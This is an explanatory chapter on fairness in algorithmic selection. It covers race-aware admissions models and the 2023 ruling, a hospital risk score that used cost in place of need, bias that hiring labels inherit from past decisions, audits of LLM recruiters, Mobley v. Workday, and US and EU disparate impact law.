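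At the universities that Friedman and colleagues studied, the tests did not underestimate disadvantaged students. Giving these students extra credit there would therefore make predictions of first-year grades less accurate, and the formal-plus view would not support it. A university can still defend the extra credit on grounds of substantive equality, since scoring 1350 at a poor school probably takes more talent or effort than scoring it at a rich one. It can also argue that these students make good use of their places, and there is some evidence for this from Texas.

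Contextual admissions shares the problem of choosing groups, and it is less transparent than a percentage plan. Students under a percentage plan can find out which class rank guarantees them a place. Applicants to a private university usually can't find out how much credit they would get for having attended a bad school, or whether two admissions officers would give them the same credit.

### A prediction that uses race

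An admissions model could also take account of context by learning how the meaning of grades and scores differs between groups. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a university which wants to admit more Black students should still use the most accurate prediction it can get, even if this means including race. Their reasoning applies to any university that cares about both academic performance and the number of Black students it admits:

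1. However many Black students the university decides to admit, it does best academically by choosing those with the highest expected performance, and the same is true for white students.
2. It therefore wants the most accurate ranking within each group, which means using every fact that improves the prediction.
3. Its concern for equity affects only how far down each list it goes.

They tested this on the survey of 1988 eighth-graders mentioned above, using 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had gone to a four-year college. In the simulation, a university admits half of the students and wants as few as possible to finish with a college average below 2.75. When 14% of the admitted students fell below that line, the share of admitted students who were Black depended on the model.

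| Model | Black students as a share of those admitted |
|---|---|
| Leaves out race | 7% |
| Adjusts the inputs so that both groups have the same average on each | 11% |
| Uses race | 19% |

The model that used race did better because high school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. A model without race applies one relationship to everyone, so it ranks some promising Black students near the bottom, below some weaker Black students. The model that removed the average differences between the groups still applied a single relationship, so it made some of the same mistakes.

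Black students made up about 10% of the sample. If the simulation counted each person once, a 19% share of the admitted half would be about 450 of the 469 Black students, or nearly all of them. An actual university would admit far fewer, so the size of the improvement from better ranking would differ.

Including race as an input also wouldn't automatically help Black applicants. A model trained on the students that Friedman and colleagues studied would predict slightly lower grades for those from underrepresented groups than for others with the same score. If a university used one cut-off for everyone, it could admit fewer of them with that model than with a race-blind one. The equity in this scheme comes from using a separate cut-off for each group, and accurate ranking reduces the resulting loss in grades.

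Both parts of the scheme use college grades as the standard of success, so the scheme doesn't identify people like Jonah, whose results don't yet show their talent. It is a better way of finding the best-qualified members of each group.

### The law since 2023

American universities can no longer use such a scheme. Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard and the University of North Carolina over their use of race in admissions, and in June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that use unlawful. Keeping separate lists for Black and white applicants would plainly breach the ruling, and using a single model with race as an input almost certainly would too.

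Under the Court's ruling, a university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if it bears on a quality such as courage or determination that the applicant would bring to the university. It may not use essays to restore the system the Court struck down. The ruling did not forbid preferences for applicants from poor families or disadvantaged schools.

The law is less clear about how far a university may use a neutral rule to admit more members of a particular race. In February 2024 the Court declined to hear a challenge to a selective public high school in Virginia that reserves places for the top students at each local middle school. This left the policy in place without endorsing it. In July 2025 the Justice Department warned institutions that receive federal money against using criteria such as neighbourhood as substitutes for race. Universities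 can therefore still use percentage plans, but those adopted for the sake of racial diversity may face challenges.

Universities probably still have more freedom to use race when checking a model than when selecting applicants with it. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article that predates the ruling, explains that discarding demographic data makes bias harder to detect. Studies like that of Friedman and colleagues require data on students' race to test whether a score predicts equally well for students of every race, and nobody gains or loses a place because of these studies.

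### Which universities require tests again

Several hundred American colleges had made entrance tests optional by early 2020, and nearly all the others did so during the pandemic. Many of the most selective now require tests again. The U.S. Department of Education lists Brown, Dartmouth, Harvard and Yale among those that had restored a requirement by autumn 2025. Yale at first accepted other examinations in place of the SAT or ACT, but the Washington Examiner's *Yale reinstates standardized testing requirement for applicants* reports that it no longer does. Columbia University's *Update on Columbia College and Columbia Engineering Testing Policy* (2026) announced that students entering in autumn 2028 will have to submit test scores. With that change, all eight Ivy League universities will have a testing requirement.

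These universities are exceptions. According to a count by FairTest, an organisation that tracks admissions policies, 161 of 2,247 colleges (7%) require scores for the 2026–27 application cycle (The Washington Times, 2026). Another 86% let applicants decide whether to submit them, and 4% ignore scores.

The University of California is the most prominent member of that last group. Its governing board voted in May 2020 to phase out the tests, partly because members thought they were biased against poor and minority students. The university's own task force had said that using scores could raise admission rates for disadvantaged students, according to the Miami Herald. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of underrepresented minorities among admitted students rose from 22% to 26% at Los Angeles and from 20% to 26% at Berkeley. These increases are consistent with the board's view, but other things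 changed in those years, including who applied.

More than 2,000 of the university's academics signed a letter in May 2026 asking for tests in science and engineering admissions, because too many new students were unprepared in maths. Rothstein replied that preparation has declined across the country and that dropping the SAT can't be the only cause. According to the *Statement from UC Academic Senate Chair Ahmet Palazoglu* (2026), the board will receive a recommendation by June 2027, and applicants for autumn 2027 don't need scores.

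One alternative under review is a test that California already gives to all its public school students in eleventh grade. Rothstein told the board that the test might predict university performance about as well as the SAT, with less evidence that scores are linked to social background. The university could also use it to see how well students did at schools where few take the SAT.

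## A hospital risk score that used cost in place of need

Researchers who studied a risk score at an American hospital found that it had been underrating Black patients' need for care. They could detect this because they had a better record of need, which the score was supposed to measure. Nobody can measure exactly how far an entrance test misjudges talent, because there is no better record of talent to compare it with.

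Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complicated illnesses. Enrolled patients get help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems use software to choose the patients. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that American health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

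*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Each patient received a new score every year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile as candidates for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

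The software used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Health systems took high predicted spending as a sign of great need and assumed that the neediest patients would benefit most from the programme.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Among patients at the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

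Cost understated Black patients' need because the health system spent less on them. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist appointments, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Earlier research suggests two explanations. Poorer patients may lack transport, child care or time off work, even with insurance. Black patients may also distrust doctors or face prejudice from them. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted significantly more preventive care than those assigned to a white one.

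A simple model shows why better prediction would not have helped. Let A = 1 for Black patients and A = 0 for white patients, and suppose that

cost = b × need − d × A + random noise

Here b is the cost of one more unit of need, and d is the shortfall in spending on Black patients. If the score is calibrated for cost, Black and white patients with the same score have the same average cost, m. Average need is then m/b for white patients and (m + d)/b for Black patients. The difference, d/b, does not depend on the score's accuracy. If each condition added $2,000 to a patient's costs and the shortfall were $1,800, Black patients would have on average 0.9 more conditions than white patients with the same score.

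### Four verdicts on one score

Whether the score was fair depends on the criterion and, for calibration, on the label.

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | The software did not receive patients' race | Met |
| Calibration for cost | At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995 | Roughly met |
| Calibration for illness | At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8 | Not met, to Black patients' disadvantage |
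| Demographic parity | About 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients scored above the 97th percentile | Not met, to Black patients' advantage |

The percentages in the last row were calculated from Black patients' shares of the sample (12%) and of those above the threshold (17.7%). Someone who checked only selection rates would have concluded that the score favoured Black patients, and a rule imposing equal rates would have given them fewer places. But Black patients were sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, so selection by need would have given them an even larger share.

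The manufacturer had a reasonable argument for predicting cost, since these programmes exist partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that the programmes don't reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent emergencies that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system that wanted only to save money would therefore do better to predict the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, which the programmes might prevent.

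### Changing the label

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share who were Black | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
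| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Each model does best on its own label and reasonably well on the others. The share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last, though a developer might think from these columns that the choice of label hardly mattered.

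The paper's abstract gives a much larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the same year, which no model could have known in advance. It also never replaced one white patient with another, so sick white patients just below the threshold were still left out. The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the label.

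Doctors did little to correct the score. The patients who eventually enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced a group that was 26.9% Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the problem. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. In a test on existing data, a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, the manufacturer and the researchers were still working on a version for hospitals to use.

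### Changing the inputs instead

A more familiar reform is to change which patient data a model uses. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties have moved away from tools that use race. Removing race could not have helped here, because the software never used it. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide by Obermeyer and others, advises developers to examine the target before the inputs. As *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes it, a model with a biased target "will be biased *regardless* of the input variables you include".

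The inputs can still affect how large the bias is. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used data from the same hospital study to train simple and complex models to predict cost. It concludes that when developers have only a proxy label, leaving out some predictors can make a model both more accurate about need and more equitable. Suppose that people who live near a hospital use it more, however ill they are. Including their address then improves the prediction of cost but makes the score a worse measure of illness. Leaving out the address is a second-best remedy for developers who cannot get a better label.

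Inputs can also be mismeasured when the label is sound, and using race may then help. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a model that relied on family history of disease, which the records captured less completely for Black participants. The model underestimated their risk when it didn't use race. Adding race raised the share of Black people in the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66% to 74%.

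### A wrong measurement and an accurate record of injustice

A label can lower a disadvantaged group's scores by mismeasuring its members or, like Jonah's grades, by accurately recording the effects of past inequality. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) connects correcting mismeasurement with formal equality, and efforts to address real inequalities with substantive equality.

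Cost was an inaccurate measure of need. If two equally ill patients differed only in their access to specialists, the one with worse access cost less and so appeared healthier. Changing the label from cost to a measure of need treats these two patients alike. A defender of formal equality should therefore support the change, because need plays the same role here as qualifications do in a competition for jobs.

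To the extent that poverty, bad housing or poor medical care made Black patients sicker, the difference between 1.9 and 1.2 chronic conditions accurately records the effects of injustice. A count of illnesses therefore fails the condition, required by the proposal to select by talent and ambition, that a proxy must not carry the effects of social origin. But the hospital programme gives places to people because they are ill, so measuring illness more accurately helped the disadvantaged group by moving them up the queue. In university admissions, Jonah's weaker mathematics counts against him, so measuring it more accurately would only confirm Ines's lead.

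The two biases can occur in the same column of data. The hospital's cost figures were an accurate record of unequal access to care. A finance director could have used the score to forecast next year's budget without mismeasuring anything, and cost became a mismeasurement only when health systems used it to decide who needed help.

As in the two imaginary worlds of lending, we cannot tell from the data alone which bias is present. Weerts and colleagues say that identifying it takes outside evidence, such as research on access to care or an established measure of health to compare with spending. They also warn that equalising selection rates is unlikely to correct a bad measurement, because it doesn't identify the people the label got wrong. At this hospital, equalising selection rates would have made the error worse.

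### Why hiring and admissions rarely allow the same check

The researchers could detect the problem because they had the software's inputs, its scores, the spending it predicted and a separate set of medical records. Few outsiders see all of these for a commercial product. An auditor with only the claims and the scores would have compared predicted cost with actual cost and found nothing wrong. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from mismeasured proxies is harder to detect than other biases whose mechanisms researchers have identified.

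The hospital also had medical records for patients who were not in the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out that the programme had greatly changed the health measures within the year. An employer or a university, by contrast, usually learns how people perform only if it selects them, and their performance depends partly on the training it gives them.

A blood sugar test can show that a patient's diabetes is severe even if the patient has never seen a specialist. Someone selecting for talent has no comparable test, because test scores, university grades and later earnings all partly reflect schooling or family money. A university could compare these measures with one another but would not know which came closest to talent.

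Even the hospital's better measure was imperfect, because patients usually get a diagnosis only if they see a doctor. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this with a model that predicts diagnosed diabetes. The model underestimates the true risk of diabetes in every group, but most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. In the hospital study, Black patients were sicker than white patients but had fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. The count of chronic conditions may therefore have missed some of Black patients' illnesses. If so, the new label removed less of the bias than the 84% reduction suggests, because the manufacturer judged the label against the same kind of count. Laboratory results are less prone to this problem, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

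### Later studies of similar scores

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same kind of bias in models trained on spending in a nationally representative survey, and found that simple corrections greatly reduced it.

Modenesi and colleagues re-examined the original score using artificial patient records that Obermeyer's team had generated from the real ones and released. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, then looked for errors among patients with similar medical histories. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, and the actual average was 1.36. But the prediction was 0.78 conditions too low for a third of the records, mostly those of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too high for healthier patients.

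This accounts for part of the racial gap, because about 49% of Black patients' records were in the group whose illness the score underestimated, compared with 33% of white patients'. The rest of the gap was between similar patients. Within that group, the score underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than white patients'. Modenesi and colleagues then trained one model on cost and another on health. Training on health reduced the overall racial gap to 0.13 conditions. It also removed the cost model's overestimate of women's illness relative to men's, a gap of 0.73 conditions that an audit by race would have missed. These results describe the artificial records and may not hold exactly for the real patients.

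A score can also fail Black patients without predicting cost. The Veterans Health Administration uses a set of models to predict which veterans will die or be hospitalized. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* mentions an early, unpublished analysis suggesting that one of these models misses Black veterans at high risk of dying within a year. The model relies heavily on age, and Black veterans tend to die younger. Death is hard to mismeasure, so if the finding holds up, the fault lies in how the model predicts, and changing the outcome it predicts would not fix it.

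Results also vary between hospitals. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* compared scores that predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital. At most hospitals in Maryland, two of the scores wrongly flagged Black patients more often and missed white patients more often, but these gaps were considerably larger at some hospitals than at others. A health system that buys a score therefore needs to check it on its own patients.

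Such checks can now be done with fewer records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that identified the biased cost label from 1,024 records, 3% of those available. The method helps a hospital choose among labels it already has, but cannot supply a missing one. But Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, writes that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect unequal treatment, while federal requirements become narrower. According to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026), Medicare stopped collecting some information on patients' race and ethnicity in July 2025. Such checks need this information.

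### What the new label could not change

Relabelling makes access to the programme follow need more closely, which is a gain for sick people whom the old score ranked too low. It adds no places, so other patients, who are less ill on average, lose theirs. It is still an assumption that the new group also benefits more from the programme, because the models predict illness rather than the effect of extra care.

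The programme also reaches people only after they have become ill. Even a perfect measure of need would not address the causes of Black patients' extra conditions, or the reasons the health system spent $1,801 a year less on them than on equally ill white patients. Under the substantive ideal, those are the main injustices, and the choice of label determines only whether the programme adds to them.

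Abebe and Kasy (2021), in *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, criticise the usual definitions of fairness for considering only how an algorithm treats people. They propose also asking how introducing the algorithm changes inequality and who has the power to choose its objective. In this case, the manufacturer chose to predict cost, health systems bought the result, and patients had no say. The correction began when independent researchers contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis.

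Ranking individual patients may not be the best use of the money. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) compare ranking individuals with allocating help by average conditions in units such as hospitals or neighbourhoods. In their mathematical model, individual predictions do better only when the units are fairly equal and the budget is large. Where hospitals differ greatly and money is short, a health system might do at least as much good by sending extra nurses to the hospitals with the sickest patients.

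## Hiring software trained on past judgements, and the law that governs it

Researchers could check the hospital's score against blood tests, but an employer has little evidence of that kind. Most of what it knows about its workers comes from earlier judgements of them, such as job offers, performance reviews and promotions. Software trained on these records learns to predict those judgements. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites a survey by the CV company MyPerfectResume in which 73% of employers used AI in hiring decisions. Half said their tools rejected up to 50% of applications before any person reviewed them.

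### How past decisions become labels

A developer who wants software to find good employees must choose a record to stand for success, such as a job offer, a high rating from a manager, a few years' stay at the firm or a promotion. Social origin can affect each of these, and the effects multiply. In one invented example, 400 people from professional families and 400 from working-class families could all do a certain job well.

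| Stage | Professional families | Working-class families | A possible reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to do the job | 400 | 400 | |
| Applied | 200 | 120 | Employees tell friends and relatives about vacancies |
| Hired | 80 | 36 | Interviewers prefer people who talk like them |
| Rated highly | 60 | 18 | Managers give the best projects to people they already trust |
| Promoted | 30 | 6 | Senior staff recommend people they know socially |

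Five times as many people from professional families end up recorded as successes, although no single step favours them by more than five to three. A model that learns what promoted employees have in common may pick up signs of a professional background, such as particular schools or unpaid internships, along with signs of ability.

The choice of label also determines whether and how people who drop out along the way appear in the data. The firm turned down 84 able working-class applicants. If the label is a job offer, they appear as failures. If the label is a rating or a promotion, they don't appear at all, and neither do the 280 who never applied.

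Retention can be biased, even though it looks more objective because no manager has to judge anyone. An employee whose parent falls ill may have to quit, while a colleague who can pay for a carer stays. The bias can also work against well-connected employees, who may leave sooner for better offers.

Weerts and colleagues give an example that matters for the proposal to select by talent and ambition. Recruiters may be slower to see ambition and self-confidence in a woman because they think of these as male qualities. An employer's best record of applicants' ambition is often a recruiter's impression, so a model trained on it would underrate ambitious women. Weerts and colleagues argue that if the recruiter's bias is discriminatory, so is a model that reproduces it.

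### Equalized odds when the label is a past decision

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups applied for jobs, and 50 in each group were qualified. Recruiters hired 40 of the qualified people in group 0, 20 of those in group 1, and nobody unqualified. We can compare a model that copies the recruiters exactly with one that finds every qualified applicant.

| Group 0 and group 1 | Copies the recruiters | Finds everyone qualified |
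|---|---|---|
| Selected | 40 and 20 | 50 and 50 |
| True positive rate, if the label is "hired" | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| False positive rate, if the label is "hired" | 0% and 0% | 17% and 38% |
| True positive rate, if the label is "qualified" | 80% and 40% | 100% and 100% |

With past hiring as the label, the copy satisfies equalized odds and the better model fails. The better model selects the qualified people whom the recruiters overlooked, 30 in group 1 but only 10 in group 0, and each of them counts as a false positive. The copy also satisfies calibration, while the better model does not. Both models satisfy equal true positive rates.

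So a good result on equalized odds shows only that the model matches past recruiters' decisions equally closely in both groups. Comparing selection rates would at least show a disparity, because the model selects 40% of one group and 20% of the other. American regulators have long treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination, and here the ratio is one half.

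The employer could get better labels by testing applicants on a sample of the work. It could also interview a few randomly chosen applicants its software rejects, to learn what the software is missing. Neither method would identify people who might have become qualified with better schooling.

### Experiments on language models as recruiters

An employer can now ask a large language model to judge applications without training it on the firm's own records. The model has still learned from human judgements in its training text and in people's feedback, but nobody can inspect those judgements as a column of labels. Researchers therefore test such models by changing one fact in an application and checking whether the model's judgement changes.

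In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) invented four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real American job postings. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. The researchers gave each of 14 models one application at a time and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview.

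The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. The gap was 1.6 points in an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results could be chance, given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested for differences by sex favoured women.

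These gaps are averages, so they can understate how often a name changes the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap in favour of Black names, the two applicants got different answers in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%. The average gap implies that the applicant with the Black name got the better answer in roughly 2,180 of these pairs and the applicant with the white name in 1,460. Under formal equality, each of these applicants has a complaint, because a name is not a qualification. Even if a model's average gap were zero, its answers could still depend on the name for many applicants.

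Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, also varied education. Eighteen models rated applicants from 0 to 100 for a job as operations manager at a logistics company. Every applicant had eight years of relevant experience and three years of strong reviews, managed 15 people and met every essential requirement. The prompt stated the applicant's race, sex, age group and citizenship, and whether they had a degree. Each model rated each of the 32 combinations ten times.

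| Difference | Average effect on the hiring score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Degree rather than no degree | +2.13 | 1.41 to 2.85 |
| Black rather than white | +1.14 | 0.67 to 1.61 |
| Woman rather than man | +0.37 | 0.17 to 0.57 |
| Old rather than young | −0.38 | −0.59 to −0.17 |

All 18 models preferred applicants with degrees. White men without degrees averaged 92.7, the lowest of the eight combinations of race, sex and education, and Black women with degrees averaged 3.7 points more. These small differences would hardly matter to an employer that interviewed everyone above 80, because the average score was almost 95, but they could decide who gets an interview at an employer that took only the top few.

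The effects of race, sex and age breach formal equality. The effect of a degree is harder to classify, because a defender of the formal ideal could call a degree a relevant qualification, or could call it irrelevant because the applicants had already shown they could do the job. For substantive equality, the degree effect is the most interesting number in the table, because family background strongly affects who goes to university. A model that adds points for a degree the job doesn't need makes the degree a more severe bottleneck, in Fishkin's sense.

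Neither study shows that language models generally favour Black applicants. Chupilkin cites other experiments in which models gave lower scores to Black men's CVs, or produced harsh judgements of speakers of African American English but favourable descriptions of Black people. The result depends on the model, the task and how the applicant's race is indicated, so an employer would have to test its own system.

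### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American lawsuit over hiring software concerns an older kind of product. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen applications. He is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. His CV lists a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none of them. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Another closely matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor.

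In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that it only supplies software and isn't covered by the discrimination statutes. The statutes apply to employers and their "agents", and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers let Workday's tools reject applicants for them. Lin gave the example of a vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, while its customers don't know this. The customers would have no intent to discriminate, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination if the law didn't cover the vendor. A spreadsheet maker is different, because a spreadsheet only carries out a rule that the employer has chosen.

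Mobley had claimed both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, and Lin dismissed that claim because Mobley had offered no facts suggesting that Workday wanted to exclude anyone. Knowing that a policy harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. Disparate impact requires no intent, but a plaintiff must identify a specific practice, show that a protected group does significantly worse, and show that the practice is the cause. Lin found it plausible that Mobley had met a common obstacle, because he had failed at the screening stage more than 100 times across many industries.

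In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday objected that many of them would not have been qualified for the jobs. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), applicants' qualifications don't matter when they seek a court order to end a discriminatory practice. The injury is losing the chance to compete on an equal footing, which can happen even to someone who would have lost a fair contest. That is close to the formal ideal, which gives people a right to a fair contest and not to a job.

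Mobley also challenges the labels, alleging that an assessment tool learns only from an employer's current staff and that the software can detect when an employer disfavours a group and then recommend its members less often. If this is true, the software passes on whatever made the current workforce unrepresentative. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reports that Workday denies training its AI this way. Workday says that its tools look only at qualifications and its customers decide how to sort and reject applicants. That defence relies on blindness to group membership, which doesn't stop a model from copying biased decisions.

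Two rulings in 2026 allowed most of the case to continue. In March, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so a higher court may have to settle the point. In June, she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that Workday's tools use gaps in employment as a sign of disability. Such gaps are neutral facts on a CV, but they are more common among people who have had cancer.

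The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's response of 10 November. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. It also says that two companies built the three features in dispute, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

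Workday's filings also show how hard the question is to answer. Its lawyers say that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages. They add that plaintiffs report rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This proves little, because rejections would be common with or without the features. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, so roughly 92% of applications failed. Finding an effect would require comparing success rates by age, with the features on and off.

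### How far American law goes beyond the formal ideal

The ban on disparate treatment comes close to enforcing formal equality. It forbids an employer to reject someone because of race or sex, and it generally protects white applicants and men in the same way. It does little to stop an employer from applying one rule to everyone when some people never had a fair chance to meet it.

Disparate impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a company in North Carolina, had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. It later opened the other departments to anyone with a high school diploma and adequate scores on two aptitude tests. Far fewer Black workers qualified, and many had attended inferior segregated schools. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that the requirements were related to the work, which white employees without diplomas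 were already doing well.

Congress wrote the rule into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991. If a plaintiff shows that a practice causes a disparity, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

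*Griggs* helped people who had been poorly schooled only because the jobs did not require what their schools had failed to teach. If a job requires advanced mathematics, the employer can choose Ines over Jonah. The warrior society's perfect test of fitness would also be lawful, since an army needs people who can fight. Disparate impact law resembles Fishkin's "formal-plus" view more than Rawls's principle, because it removes only barriers that don't measure qualifications.

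For hiring software, disparate impact law goes further than equalized odds. The model that copied past recruiters satisfied equalized odds because it made no errors when measured against their decisions, but its selection rates of 40% and 20% could still start a disparate impact claim. The employer would then have to show that the model predicts performance at work, and its agreement with the recruiters would be weak evidence of that. An employer that expects such a claim has a reason to look for a better label than the recruiters' decisions.

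### The order against disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which aimed to end federal reliance on disparate impact wherever possible. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using the theory. The order opens with a commitment to "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes", where equality of opportunity means the formal ideal.

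The case for the order is that the law should treat people as individuals. If an employer risks a lawsuit whenever its hiring rates differ, it may be safest to make the rates match, which means paying attention to race. New Haven, for example, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment. Supporters can add that groups differ in qualifications for many reasons an employer didn't cause, and that proving a requirement necessary costs money even when the requirement is sound.

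Defenders of disparate impact reply that intent is very hard to prove, and harder still with software. A model has no motives, and its developer may never have thought about race. The judge dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination at an early stage, leaving disparate impact as his only way to challenge what the tools do. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, which represents older Americans, has backed the theory in his case. The rule can also help employers hire on merit, since dropping a pointless requirement lets them choose from more people who can do the job.

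The order's objection is strong against employers who adjust results to avoid a disparity. It is much weaker against asking employers to show that their criteria measure something the job needs, because formal equality requires selection on relevant qualifications. Supporters of formal equality therefore have good reason to keep this legal requirement, particularly for models whose criteria nobody chose or can easily read.

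Federal agencies have since cut back enforcement based on disparate impact. The EEOC had supported Mobley in 2024, citing its own guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms. It later deleted that guidance, and in September 2025 it told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025, and the consumer finance regulator removed it from its credit rules in 2026.

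But a president cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue. Lin ruled on the age claims almost a year after the order, relying partly on the EEOC's long-standing view that the age law protects applicants. The burden has shifted to people like Mobley, who must pay for experts and fight for data that a federal agency could have demanded.

### Bias preservation in European law

European Union law makes a similar division. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Weerts and colleagues associate the ban on direct discrimination with formal equality and the ban on indirect discrimination with a limited form of substantive equality. For example, an employer who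 bases a new recruit's pay on their previous salary may indirectly discriminate against women, because this carries an existing pay gap into the new job. The limits are also similar to those in America. A court may accept a selection procedure that reflects differences in education, even if past discrimination helped cause them.

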